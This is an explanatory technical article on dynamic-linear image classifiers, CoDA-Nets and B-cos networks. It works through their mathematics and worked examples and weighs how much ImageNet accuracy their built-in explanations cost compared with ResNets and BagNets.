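# B-cos and dynamic-linear networks on ImageNet: how much accuracy does a built-in explanation cost?

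## What is a dynamic-linear network, and why was it expected to cost accuracy?

A dynamic-linear network is a neural network whose output for any input x is W(x)x, where the matrix W(x) depends on x. In a dynamic-linear image classifier, each class score is a weighted sum of pixel values, and the weights can serve as an explanation of the score. CoDA-Nets (2021) and B-cos networks (2022 onwards) are two families of such classifiers, both from a group around the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken. Their training also pushes W(x) to resemble the image patterns it responds to, so that a person can read it. Constraints often make a model worse at its task, and there were reasons to expect that these would reduce accuracy.

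### ImageNet, ResNets and vision transformers

Researchers usually measure such a loss on ImageNet-1k (or ImageNet), a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It has about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images (*Batch Normalization with Enhanced Linear Transformation*, 2020). A classifier gives each image one score per class. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images whose labelled class scores highest. Some papers instead give top-5 accuracy, the share whose labelled class is among the five highest-scoring, which is never lower than top-1 accuracy. Differences in accuracy are in percentage points (p.p.), and 1 p.p. is 500 validation images.

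The residual network, or ResNet, dates from 2015 and is still a common baseline against which researchers compare new designs. It is a convolutional neural network (CNN), in which each layer slides small filters over the image or the previous layer's output. Skip connections add the input of a block of layers to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable. Between the filters, batch normalisation layers rescale the values and ReLU functions replace every negative number with zero. ResNet-50 is the version with 50 layers.

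A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. For each patch, its attention layers then compute a weighted sum over all the patches, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. Attention alone doesn't take a patch's position into account, so the network adds a position code to each vector. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) noted that transformers by then often surpassed CNNs.

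### Explanations added afterwards and explanations inside the model

Most explanations of such networks are post-hoc, meaning they are computed for a trained network that was not designed to be explained. Some methods blank out parts of the image and record how the score changes. Others trace the score back through the layers. The result is usually a heatmap over the image.

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against relying on separate explanations of a model in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argued that such an explanation cannot be entirely faithful, because one that matched the model's computation everywhere would itself be the model, making the original unnecessary. In her example from vision, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a photograph of a husky, so a user learns which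 region matters but not what the network does with it.

The alternative is a model whose explanation is part of its computation. *SIC* (2025), a paper on interpretable image classifiers, uses the simple example of logistic regression, where each coefficient directly gives the effect of one feature on the prediction. A dynamic-linear network keeps this property but has a different set of coefficients for every image.

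### Why an ordinary ReLU network does not already explain itself

Standard networks come close to this form. For a given image, each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero. Once it is fixed which ReLUs pass their values on, the rest of the network is only multiplication and addition, so it reduces to one matrix W(x) and one vector of constants b(x), and the output is W(x)x + b(x).

A network with two input variables and two hidden units illustrates this. Its hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its score is 3h₁ + 2h₂ − 2. The first input in the table activates only h₁, and the second activates only h₂.

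| Input x | W(x) | Contributions of x₁ and x₂ | Sum of contributions | b(x) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (6, −3) | 12 and −3 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| (1, 4) | (−2, 2) | −2 and 8 | 6 | −4 | 2 |

Each contribution is a weight times its input. For an image, the contribution map shows these values across the pixels. An explanation is complete if its contributions add up exactly to the class score. The explanation here is incomplete because the map leaves out the constants. For the second input, the contributions add up to 6, but the constants subtract 4, so the class score is 2.

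*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019), which proved this decomposition for ReLU networks in general, gives an example in which the constants supply the whole score. For the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output at x = 2 is 1, but the weight on the input is zero. The paper also observes that in practical networks the constants hidden in batch normalisation, which come from running averages of the training data, are often much larger than the explicit ones.

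The obvious remedy is to make the network bias-free, with no added constants in any layer. In the small example, the scores then become 9 and 6, the sums of the contributions. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, tried this on ImageNet by training three networks with and without bias terms. Without them, top-5 accuracy fell from 79.21% to 78.54% for AlexNet and from 90.44% to 90.25% for VGG16, both older CNNs, and from 92.56% to 91.12% for a variant of ResNet-50. Hesse et al. had expected larger drops because earlier work treated bias terms as important, and they warn that the result may not hold for every network. Still, the results suggest that completeness alone reduces accuracy only slightly, since the largest drop in top-5 accuracy was 1.44 p.p.

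Completeness alone is also worth little. For any classifier with scores f(x), we can define W(x) = f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector. Then W(x)x = f(x) for every non-zero image, so the contributions add up exactly to the score. But each pixel's share of the score is its squared brightness divided by the total squared brightness, whatever the class. An explanation has to come from the weights the network actually computes with, and a person has to be able to interpret those weights.

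In ReLU networks, a row of W(x) drawn as a picture tends to look like noise. Böhle and colleagues describe these linear summaries as accurate but not intuitively interpretable, and add that they tend to do poorly on quantitative tests of explanations. One reason is that a linear classifier is trained to separate the classes, so it must cancel whatever else is in the picture, such as the background. Its best weights therefore need not look like the object. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) give another reason in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, which introduced CoDA-Nets. They write that the network selects its linear map in a highly non-linear way, so the contributions do not seem to represent the learnt parameters well.

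Both CoDA-Nets and B-cos networks bound each unit's output so that it reaches its maximum only when the unit's weights and input point in the same direction. During training, this creates alignment pressure, which pushes the weights towards the direction of their inputs.

### The dispute over a trade-off

The general expectation of a loss in accuracy comes from ranking types of model by how interpretable they are. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, puts rule sets, decision trees and linear models at the interpretable end and notes that their simplicity often brings modest accuracy, particularly on complex tasks. Deep networks can capture structure in high-dimensional data, but people cannot readily follow their decisions. If complexity makes models both more accurate and harder to interpret, then more interpretable models should be less accurate.

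There were also more specific reasons to expect dynamic-linear networks to lose accuracy. A network without bias terms must output zero for an all-zero input, even if the task needs a different output. Alignment pressure restricts the weights further, since a weight vector that has to point towards its input is less free to cancel a distracting background. The early designs also left out components that CNN designers had relied on for years. *B-cos Networks* (2022) describes models without batch normalisation, ReLU or max-pooling.

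Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She reproduces a widely copied diagram from the US defence research agency DARPA, in which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises, and points out that it is not based on data and its axes have no units. Her evidence comes largely from structured data, where each feature already has a meaning. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, but being able to interpret the results and then reprocess the data improved accuracy significantly.

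Rudin also gives a reason why accurate interpretable models might exist in many fields. With a finite dataset, there are usually many models that come close to the best accuracy but differ in their individual predictions. She calls this collection the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains some functions that simpler ones approximate well, and so probably an interpretable model too. The argument doesn't include a method for finding that model, and Rudin grants that the search may be hard, because constrained optimisation is generally harder than unconstrained optimisation.

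It is less clear how far this carries over to ImageNet. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. Her counterexample is the prototype network, which compares parts of a test image with stored parts of training images, such as a sparrow's head. She reports that it is approximately as accurate as the network it came from. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, doubted the explanation because the network compares internal representations, which can be similar for two images that share no feature a person would recognise.

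Evidence from outside vision is also mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews two empirical studies. In the first, opaque ensembles were more accurate than decision trees and decision lists on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks, but by a limited margin. The second, which used real policy problems, found no direct trade-off and found that the supposedly interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

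### BagNets as a yardstick

The one clear precedent on ImageNet was BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge built to classify an image from small patches, ignoring how the patches are arranged. They replaced most of the 3×3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1×1 filters, so that each value in the last layer depends on a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side. A linear classifier computes each patch's evidence for every class, and the class score is the average of that evidence over all patches. A heatmap of the evidence therefore shows exactly how much each patch contributes to the score, but it doesn't explain how the deep network computes the evidence from the pixels in a patch.

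The heatmaps showed, for example, that BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by human fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. But a BagNet's score cannot depend on how distant parts of an image fit together, so an image of five unconnected wheels would carry more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

Brendel and Bethge report that BagNet reaches a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches. The 17-pixel version is about as accurate as AlexNet from 2012. The ResNet-50 variant that Hesse and colleagues trained reached 92.56% on this lenient measure, about 5 percentage points higher than the 33-pixel BagNet.

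Top-1 accuracy shows a wider gap. *PatchGuard* (2020), a paper on defending classifiers against tampered image regions, reports 76.1% for ResNet-50 and 56.5% for a BagNet, apparently the 17-pixel version that it uses by default. The difference is 19.6 p.p., or 9,800 validation images. The 33-pixel version does better. *PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) adds an attack detector to it and reports 62.9% on untampered images. The detector can replace a prediction with an alarm but cannot correct a wrong one, so the network alone must score at least 62.9%, which puts it at most about 13 p.p. behind ResNet-50.

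Brendel and Bethge argued that some users would accept this tradeoff, since for many purposes it can be desirable "to trade a bit of accuracy for better interpretability". A loss of 13 to 20 p.p. is substantial by ImageNet standards, and a later design that lost only 1 or 2 p.p. would be easier to accept.

### What "cost" can mean

BagNet is 19.6 percentage points less accurate than ResNet-50, which has the same architecture, or nearly the same, without the built-in explanation. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the design, if both networks were trained the same way.

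A user choosing a classifier cares more about how much accuracy it loses against the best model available. That loss can differ considerably from the loss against the same architecture, because better training can raise the accuracy of existing models. Better training recipes alone have taken the unchanged ResNet-50 from about 76% to above 80% top-1 accuracy. An interpretable network that matches the older figure therefore shows no loss against the original ResNet-50, but is still several points less accurate than a model the user could have chosen.

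BagNets are also slower, which accuracy does not measure. They process around 155 images per second, compared with 570 for a standard ResNet-50, because their layers shrink the image less.

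## How did CoDA-Nets work, and how far did they get on ImageNet?

CoDA-Nets (Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks) are built from units that compute new weights for every input. A limit on the length of these weights creates pressure for them to align with the input. Unlike BagNets, CoDA-Nets are not restricted to small patches. They were introduced in a 2021 paper, and a longer successor, *Optimising for Interpretability* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021), adds a more efficient version of the unit and the only CoDA-Net results on the full ImageNet dataset.

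### The Dynamic Alignment Unit

An ordinary unit in a CNN has a fixed weight vector w and outputs the dot product wᵀx. A Dynamic Alignment Unit (DAU) first computes its weights from the input and then takes the dot product:

w(x) = g(ABx + b)

DAU(x) = w(x)ᵀx

If the input x has d numbers, the matrix B reduces them to r numbers and the matrix A expands these back to d. The unit then adds a vector b, and the function g changes the length of the result but not its direction. Training adjusts A, B and b. Because x also determines the weights, the output is not a linear function of x, and the network doesn't need ReLUs. The explanation is still complete with b included, because b is part of the weights and isn't added to the output.

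The unit's rank, r, is usually much smaller than d, which saves parameters. A 3×3 filter over 64 channels takes 576 inputs, so a single 576×576 matrix would have 331,776 entries, while A and B with r = 64 have 73,728 in total. An ordinary filter of that size has only 576 weights.

A low rank also rules out a trivial solution. If AB were the identity matrix and b were zero, w(x) would point along x for every input, and the unit would respond equally well to any pattern. A low-rank unit can align with only some patterns, so training has to select them.

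The function g keeps the weight vector from growing longer than 1. One version, L2, divides the vector by its length, so the result always has length 1. Another, SQ (for "squashing"), turns a length n into n²/(1 + n²), so that 3 becomes 0.9 and 0.5 becomes 0.2. A dot product is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle θ between the vectors, which gives

DAU(x) = ‖w(x)‖ ‖x‖ cos θ ≤ ‖x‖.

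Suppose the input is (3, 4), which has length 5. The weights (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction and give the maximum output of 5. The weights (1, 0) are just as long but give 3, and (0.8, −0.6), at a right angle to the input, give 0. An ordinary unit could get a larger output by making its weights longer, so that (10, 0) gives 30, but a DAU can only turn its weights towards the input. The weights point in exactly the same direction as the input only if ABx + b is a positive multiple of x, which means x is an eigenvector of the transformation.

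Böhle and colleagues illustrated this by training one unit of rank 3 to maximise its output over 3,072 noisy copies of three handwritten digits. The three eigenvectors of AB were the digits without the noise, because those directions align best with the copies on average. The result resembles principal component analysis, which finds the few directions that best summarise a dataset.

A classifier needs one such unit per class. Training raises the output of the unit for the correct class and lowers the outputs of the other units, so the weights pick up patterns that distinguish the classes. In an experiment with noisy digits, the background noise did not appear in the weights. In a 3 that the classifier mistook for a 5, the overly long stroke at the top had negative weights.

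### From one unit to a network

In a CoDA-Net, a DAU takes the place of each convolutional filter, so the filter itself changes from one position in the image to the next. If a₁ is the output of the first layer and a₂ that of the second, then a₁ = W₁(x)x and a₂ = W₂(a₁)a₁. Substituting one into the other gives a₂ = W₂(a₁)W₁(x)x. For a network with L layers, the matrix for the whole computation is

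W(x) = W_L(a_{L−1}) ⋯ W₂(a₁)W₁(x).

In *Towards Designing Inherently Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Böhle (2024) explains a class score with a single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, instead of multiplying these matrices. As long as the software treats the dynamic weights as constants, this pass gives the row of W(x) for the class, and with it the contribution map.

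The limit on each unit's output also limits the network's class scores, whatever its parameters. A class score gets close to its maximum only if units in every layer align with their inputs.

As a side effect, bright pixels have an advantage, because a black pixel has the colour values (0, 0, 0) and can contribute nothing. Böhle and colleagues therefore feed the network the image together with its negative, so that a black pixel becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1).

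### Temperature and the price of alignment

The pressure on the weights to align can fade during training. The loss function, binary cross-entropy, turns each class score into a probability, and the push towards a higher score for the correct class is proportional to 1 minus that probability. Once the network classifies the training images confidently, almost no push remains, even if the weights are still poorly aligned.

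To fix this, CoDA-Nets divide the network's output by a constant T, the temperature, before computing the loss. Suppose the output for the correct class is 100. With T = 10, the score is 10 and the probability is 0.99995, so training barely pushes the output higher. With T = 1,000, the score is only 0.1 and the probability is 0.52, so training keeps pushing the output up. Because the weights cannot grow longer, the output can increase only if they align better with the input.

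Raising the temperature T therefore increases alignment pressure. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel images in 10 classes, this reduced accuracy slightly, from 93.6% at T = 10, the most accurate setting, to 93.2% at T = 1,000. The explanations improved as T rose, as measured by the localisation score, which tests whether a contribution map points to the right image in a grid.

The difference of 0.4 p.p. is 40 of the 10,000 test images, and chance could account for part of it. But Böhle and colleagues found that accuracy tended to fall as T increased, and they acknowledge a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Because this comparison changes only the alignment pressure and uses the same architecture, it is the clearest evidence in the CoDA-Net papers of how much accuracy is lost to alignment, though it covers only small images.

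### Why CoDA-Nets were expensive to train

A CoDA layer computes many weights because its filters change from one position to the next. In the network that Böhle and colleagues built for ImageNet images, the third layer has 32 units with 288 weights each, applied at 80 × 80 positions. An ordinary layer would reuse the same 9,216 weights at every position, but the CoDA layer computes about 59 million for each image. At four bytes per weight, these take up 3.8 GB for a batch of 16 images.

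The cheaper unit in Böhle and colleagues' second paper avoids computing these weights explicitly. Without b, the unnormalised weight vector is ABx, and its length can never exceed ‖A‖‖Bx‖, where ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. Dividing by this upper limit, instead of by the exact length, still keeps the weights no longer than 1. The output becomes

(Bx)ᵀ(Aᵀx) / (‖A‖‖Bx‖),

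which is a dot product of two vectors with r numbers each. The unit never has to form the much longer vector w(x).

Böhle and colleagues compared the SQ version and the cheaper one in the same ImageNet architecture, over about 8,000 training steps with 16 images each:

| Version | GPU memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SQ | 30.0 GB | 14.1 minutes |
| Cheaper unit | 9.7 GB | 8.7 minutes |

These steps cover about 128,000 images, a tenth of ImageNet's training set. At that speed, 60 passes over the full set on one GPU would take almost six days with SQ and more than three and a half with the faster unit. A single run was possible in principle, but finding a good architecture usually takes many runs. Böhle and colleagues said that trained CoDA-Nets were as fast as a typical ResNet, and attributed the slow training partly to the lack of optimised GPU code.

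### Accuracy on small images

The CoDA-Nets in these papers have nine layers, without skip connections or batch normalisation between them. The table compares their accuracy on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (200 classes of 64×64-pixel images) with the ResNet and VGG figures that Böhle and colleagues cite. The parameter counts come from Böhle's thesis. Augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the images.

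| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CoDA-Net, L2 | 8 million | 93.0% |
| | CoDA-Net, SQ | 8 million | 93.2% |
| | CoDA-Net, cheaper unit | 7 million | 94.0% |
| | The same with an ordinary first layer | 7 million | 94.1% |
| | VGG-19 | 20 million | 93.4% |
| | ResNet-110 | 2 million | 93.6% |
| TinyImageNet | CoDA-Net, SQ | 62 million | 54.4% |
| | The same with augmentation | 62 million | 58.4% |
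| | ResNet-34 | 22 million | 52.0% |
| | VGG-16 | 138 million | 52.2% |
| | The same with augmentation | 138 million | 56.4% |
| | ResNet-110 | 2 million | 56.6% |

Böhle and colleagues conclude that CoDA-Nets are on par with the VGG and ResNet families, but they took the figures for the standard networks from other publications rather than training those networks themselves. The ResNet-34 figure comes from a student report on a Stanford course website, and the VGG-16 figures come from a project page. The figures also depend on the source. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the first CoDA-Net paper cites 91.5% and the second cites 93.4%. That gap of 1.9 percentage points is larger than most of the differences the comparison is meant to measure.

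Böhle and colleagues present the cited figures as a gauge, not as the state of the art. Wide ResNets, which have more channels per layer, did better, with 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and 63.8% on TinyImageNet. In the first paper, a larger CoDA-Net with 28 million parameters and strong augmentation reached 96.5% on CIFAR-10, against a cited 95.8% for a wide ResNet with the same kind of augmentation. The table therefore suggests only that CoDA-Nets reached the range of ordinary CNNs on small images, often with more parameters than the ResNets used.

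### A pure CoDA-Net on 100 ImageNet classes

Neither 2021 paper includes a pure CoDA-Net trained on all of ImageNet. In the first, Böhle and colleagues write that they were "not yet able to generate results for the full ImageNet dataset". They instead trained one on the first 100 of the 1,000 classes and used it mainly to illustrate its explanations, such as contribution maps that highlight the eyespots on a peacock's feathers.

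The supplements to both papers give the CoDA-Net's ImageNet accuracy, along with a fairer comparison than the one on small images. The CoDA-Net, with 48 million parameters, reached a top-1 accuracy of 76.5%. Böhle and colleagues also trained four ResNet-50s with the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size and augmentation, which reached 79.16%, 79.04%, 78.86% and 78.70%. The CoDA-Net is 2.66 percentage points behind the best of them and 2.2 behind the worst. The four ResNets differ by less than half a point, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

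The 76.5% is not comparable to the 76.1% that a standard ResNet-50 reaches on the full dataset, because with only 100 classes there are far fewer wrong answers to choose from. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because Böhle and colleagues expected that better training could improve both kinds of network, and training took too long for them to tune the CoDA-Net properly.

Moving to 1,000 classes would have made the network larger as well as slower to train. The last layer has one unit per class, and each unit has its own matrix A with 147,456 entries. That layer has about 15 million parameters for 100 classes and would need about 147 million for 1,000, several times as many as a whole ResNet-50.

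### Hybrids on the full dataset

For the full ImageNet, Böhle and colleagues kept most of a pretrained ResNet-50 frozen and trained only new CoDA layers at its end. Each new layer replaced one segment of the original network. The segments were the final classification layer with its pooling and the residual blocks before it.

| Segments replaced | Top-1 accuracy | Difference from ResNet-50 | Validation images lost |
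|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1% | | |
| 2 | 74.7% | −1.4 p.p. | 700 |
| 3 | 73.3% | −2.8 p.p. | 1,400 |
| 4 | 71.7% | −4.4 p.p. | 2,200 |
| 5 | 71.4% | −4.7 p.p. | 2,350 |

Accuracy falls with every replacement. In the last row, it is down 4.7 percentage points, even though at most 5 of ResNet-50's 16 residual blocks have been replaced.

In the same experiment on CIFAR-10, all four hybrids matched or beat the base model, a ResNet-56 with an accuracy of 93.4%. They reached 93.6%, 93.4%, 93.6% and 93.8%. The last was the most accurate, even though it kept only the first convolution and its batch normalisation. Matching the base model on ten classes of tiny images evidently doesn't rule out a loss of several points on ImageNet.

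It is harder to say how much of the ImageNet drop is due to alignment, because the hybrids also differ from the original ResNet-50 in other ways. One CoDA layer replaces a residual block of three convolutions. The units have a rank of only 8, and an extra projection shrinks their inputs, because the late ResNet layers have up to 2,048 channels. The new layers also had to work with features that the ResNet had learnt for its own last layers. Training ordinary layers of similar size on the same frozen features would have separated these effects from alignment, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. Böhle and colleagues were sure that a better architecture, or further training of the frozen part, would improve the results.

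### What the hybrids leave unexplained

The hybrids gained what Böhle and colleagues call interpretable depth, which is how far back from the output they can cut a network before its localisation score drops sharply. To measure it, they cut the network at some layer and treat the activations there as the input. The matrix for the remaining layers then assigns a contribution to each position in that layer's feature map, and they evaluate these contributions with the localisation score.

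Replacing more segments moved that point further back. On CIFAR-10, the maps localised the classes well when every layer after the cut was a CoDA layer, but the localisation score dropped once those layers included a ResNet block. For any given input, a ResNet block is also linear apart from its constants, so the drop is evidence that linearity without alignment is not enough for a useful explanation.

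An explanation that starts at an intermediate layer shows which features the class score used and where they were in the feature map, but not how the ResNet computed them from the pixels. BagNets have a similar limitation, but each of their features depends on a patch of at most 33 × 33 pixels. In the hybrids, ResNet-50's filter sizes and strides allow each feature to depend on a region more than 200 pixels on a side, nearly the whole image. A contribution at the top left of the map could therefore come from an object elsewhere in the image.

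Even a much smaller ordinary part can make the contribution maps misleading. The CIFAR-10 model with an ordinary first layer computes its features from patches of only 3×3 pixels. When Böhle and colleagues deleted the features with the lowest contributions, the network's confidence hardly fell, as expected if the contributions are correct. When they instead deleted the pixels at the centres of those patches, confidence fell faster. They warn that such maps are easy to misread, because a feature's contribution does not determine how much of it belongs to each pixel in the patch. They suggest limiting the region that each feature can depend on, which would make the hybrids more like BagNets.

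On the full ImageNet, CoDA layers had explained only the last part of a network, and they had lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4.7 p.p. Explaining a network's scores down to the pixels required a unit that needed little enough computation to use in every layer, and preferably one that fitted into architectures researchers had already tuned. *B-cos Networks* introduced such a unit, the B-cos transformation, in 2022. It keeps the limit on the output but gives each unit a single fixed weight vector, so the network no longer has to compute new filters at every position.

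## How does the B-cos transformation build an explanation into the weights?

The output of a B-cos unit shrinks when its weights and input point in different directions. How much it shrinks depends on the input, so a network of these units is dynamic-linear.

### From the dot product to B-cos

With θ again as the angle between the weights w and the input x, an ordinary unit outputs the dot product

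wᵀx = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

The B-cos transformation makes two changes. It divides the weight vector by its length, which gives a vector ŵ of length 1, and it raises the absolute value of the cosine to the power B:

B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ |cos θ|^B sgn(cos θ)

The factor sgn is 1 for a positive cosine and −1 for a negative one, so the output has the same sign as the cosine. The designer chooses B, which is at least 1, before training.

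A second form shows how close this is to an ordinary unit. The sign of a number is the number divided by its absolute value, so sgn(cos θ) = cos θ / |cos θ|. Substituting this cancels one factor of |cos θ|:

B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ cos θ |cos θ|^(B−1) = (ŵᵀx) |cos θ|^(B−1)

Because ŵ has length 1, ‖x‖ cos θ is the dot product ŵᵀx. A B-cos unit therefore computes this dot product and multiplies it by |cos θ|^(B−1), a factor between 0 and 1. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) applies this factor to the weights instead. The unit's weights for the input x are |cos θ|^(B−1) ŵ, and its output is their dot product with x.

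For example, the input (3, 4) has length 5, and its cosine with the weights (1, 0) is 3/5 = 0.6. The dot product is 3, and with B = 2 the unit multiplies it by 0.6 and outputs 1.8. The weights (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as the input, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5 for every B.

| B | Output with weights (1, 0) | Output with weights (0.6, 0.8) | Angle at which the output falls to half its maximum |
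|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5 | 60° |
| 1.25 | 2.64 | 5 | 55° |
| 2 | 1.80 | 5 | 45° |
| 2.5 | 1.39 | 5 | 41° |
| 10 | 0.03 | 5 | 21° |

At B = 1 the unit is linear. As B grows, it responds to a narrower range of directions around its weights.

A convolutional B-cos layer needs much less extra computation than a CoDA layer. The software runs an ordinary convolution with filters of length 1, computes the length of each image patch once for all filters, and divides the convolution's outputs by these lengths to get the cosines. If the CoDA layer that computed about 59 million weights per image were a B-cos layer, it would reuse 9,216 fixed weights at every position and compute only 204,800 scaling factors, one for each output.

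### A worked example with two layers

Suppose the two units above, with B = 2, form the first layer of a network. For the input (3, 4), they output 1.8 and 5. A second-layer unit with weights (0, 1) and B = 2 takes these two numbers as its input.

The vector (1.8, 5) has length 5.314, and its dot product with (0, 1) is 5. The cosine is therefore 5/5.314 = 0.941, and the network's output is 5 × 0.941 = 4.70.

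To explain this output, we multiply the scaled weights of the two layers. The first layer's scaled matrix has the rows 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0) and 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8). The second layer's scaled weights are 0.941 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.941). Their product is (0.565, 0.753), the effective weights of the whole network for this input. The first input value contributes 3 × 0.565 = 1.69 and the second 4 × 0.753 = 3.01, which add up to the output of 4.70.

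The same multiplication works for any number of layers. Skip connections and average pooling are already linear, so they fit in without changes.

Unlike a Dynamic Alignment Unit, a single B-cos unit cannot change the direction of its weights, but a network of them can change the direction of its effective weights because the scaling factors are larger for units that better match the input. For example, if the second-layer unit combines both first-layer units with weights (0.6, 0.8), the effective weights at B = 1 point 31° above the horizontal axis for every input. At B = 2, they turn towards the input, to 37° for the input (3, 4), which lies at 53°, and to 23° for the input (5, 0), which lies at 0°.

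The explanation treats the scaling factors as constants, although they also depend on the input. For the first-layer unit with weights (1, 0), the second input value contributes nothing. Yet if that value were 0 instead of 4, the cosine would be 1 and the unit would output 3 instead of 1.8. The contributions leave out this effect on the scaling factor. The ordinary gradient includes it, and multiplying the gradient by the input gives contributions of 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8. Both explanations are therefore complete, and Böhle and colleagues chose the one that keeps the direction of the learnt weights.

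### Why training aligns the weights

A B-cos unit reaches its maximum output, ‖x‖, only if its weights point in the same direction as the input. *B-cos Networks* argues, as the CoDA-Net papers do, that the whole network's output also has a maximum, which it reaches only if the units in every layer align with their inputs.

A useful classifier cannot reach this limit, because the weight vectors of all the units in a layer would have to point in the same direction, and the layer could no longer distinguish different patterns. Training pushes the weights toward the limit, but the argument doesn't establish how close they get.

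Like CoDA-Nets, B-cos networks use a binary cross-entropy loss, which turns each class score into a separate probability, so the correct class needs a large score of its own. The more common softmax loss depends only on the differences between class scores, so a network can reduce it without making any score large.

Böhle and colleagues divide each class score by a temperature T and add a constant, log(1/(C − 1)) for C classes, before computing the probability. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this constant is −6.9, so a score of zero gives a probability of 0.1%. The score divided by T has to be 6.9 for a probability of 50% and 11.5 for 99%. They add the same constant for every class, and only after computing the class score, so the contributions still add up to that score.

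A larger B increases the pressure to align because it penalises poor alignment more heavily in every layer. If the cosine were 0.9 in each of ten successive layers, the combined factor would be 0.35 at B = 1 and 0.12 at B = 2. B thus acts much like the temperature in CoDA-Nets, and a high B also tends to lower accuracy.

Böhle and colleagues illustrate the effect with two small classification problems. Both contain the same cluster of points for one class, but the other class's points lie in different places. At B = 1, the best weights for the shared cluster differ considerably between the two problems. At higher B, the best weights are the same in both problems and point towards the cluster. The weights then reflect what the class looks like, whereas a linear classifier's weights reflect how the class differs from the alternatives.

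*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* summarizes this as a rule: if B is large and a unit's output is not negligible, its weights and input are aligned. The rule is only approximate at moderate values of B. At B = 2, a unit whose weights and input have a cosine similarity of 0.6 still produces 36% of its maximum output, which can be large if the input has a large norm.

Researchers disagree about whether alignment requires a special architecture. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends B-cos to graphs, repeats the usual view that the effective weights of ReLU networks generally have no comparable meaning. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) reports meaningful alignment in standard pretrained networks without modifying them. Its method softens the backward pass to approximate an average of the effective weights around the input. This average may be easier to read,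 but it isn't the exact matrix the network applied to the image, so the contributions computed from it may not add up to the class score.

### The same operation in 2018

Before the B-cos transformation had its name, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested an operation in *Decoupled Networks* that is equivalent to it with B = 2, up to a constant factor. They wanted to improve accuracy. They argued that the length of a feature vector mainly reflects variation within a class, while its angle reflects differences between classes. The dot product multiplies the two in one fixed way, and they tried other combinations. *B-cos Networks* acknowledges the overlap and gives interpretability as its reason for using the operation.

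Liu and colleagues used it in a nine-layer CNN on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes:

| Network | Accuracy with ReLU | Accuracy without ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 73.99% | 41.76% |
| The operation equivalent to B = 2 | 74.86% | 75.64% |

Without ReLU, an ordinary network loses most of its ability to model non-linear relationships, but the B-cos transformation is itself non-linear. The B-cos network was 1.65 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network with ReLU. So the exponent need not reduce accuracy, at least on small images and in networks that keep the constants in batch normalisation.

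These experiments provide less evidence about ImageNet. In their ImageNet tests with a standard ResNet-18, Liu and colleagues used the plain cosine, which corresponds to B = 1. They noticed that their networks sometimes got stuck at poor solutions on large datasets, so they started these runs from the weights of a trained ordinary CNN.

On CIFAR-100, the version equivalent to B = 2 failed to train without batch normalisation, probably because its outputs shrink from layer to layer. Böhle and colleagues met the same problem. Before training, a unit's weights point in a random direction, which in a space with many dimensions is nearly at a right angle to any given input. For a filter with 576 inputs, the average size of the output is about 1/30 of the input's length at B = 1 but only 1/576 at B = 2, so hardly any signal remains after several layers at B = 2.

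*B-cos Networks* solved this without normalisation by multiplying every layer's output by a constant, which was s/√d for an ImageNet layer with d inputs. Böhle and colleagues set s to 100 for ResNets and DenseNets, 200 for InceptionNet and 1,000 for VGG. They also chose a separate temperature for each architecture, from 0.001 for DenseNets to 10 for ResNets. They found these values by experiment, so each new architecture needed its own tuning.

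### Normalisation without added constants

The longer version of the work, which appeared in 2023 and in a journal in 2024, brings normalisation back. Böhle and colleagues describe the resulting models as more efficient and easier to train than the original ones. A standard normalisation layer computes

(x − mean) / √variance × γ + β,

where γ and β are numbers that the network learns. Dividing by the standard deviation is not linear, but it can be treated like the B-cos scaling factor, as a multiplication by a number that depends on the input. The constants are a bigger problem, because they add to the class score without appearing in the contribution map.

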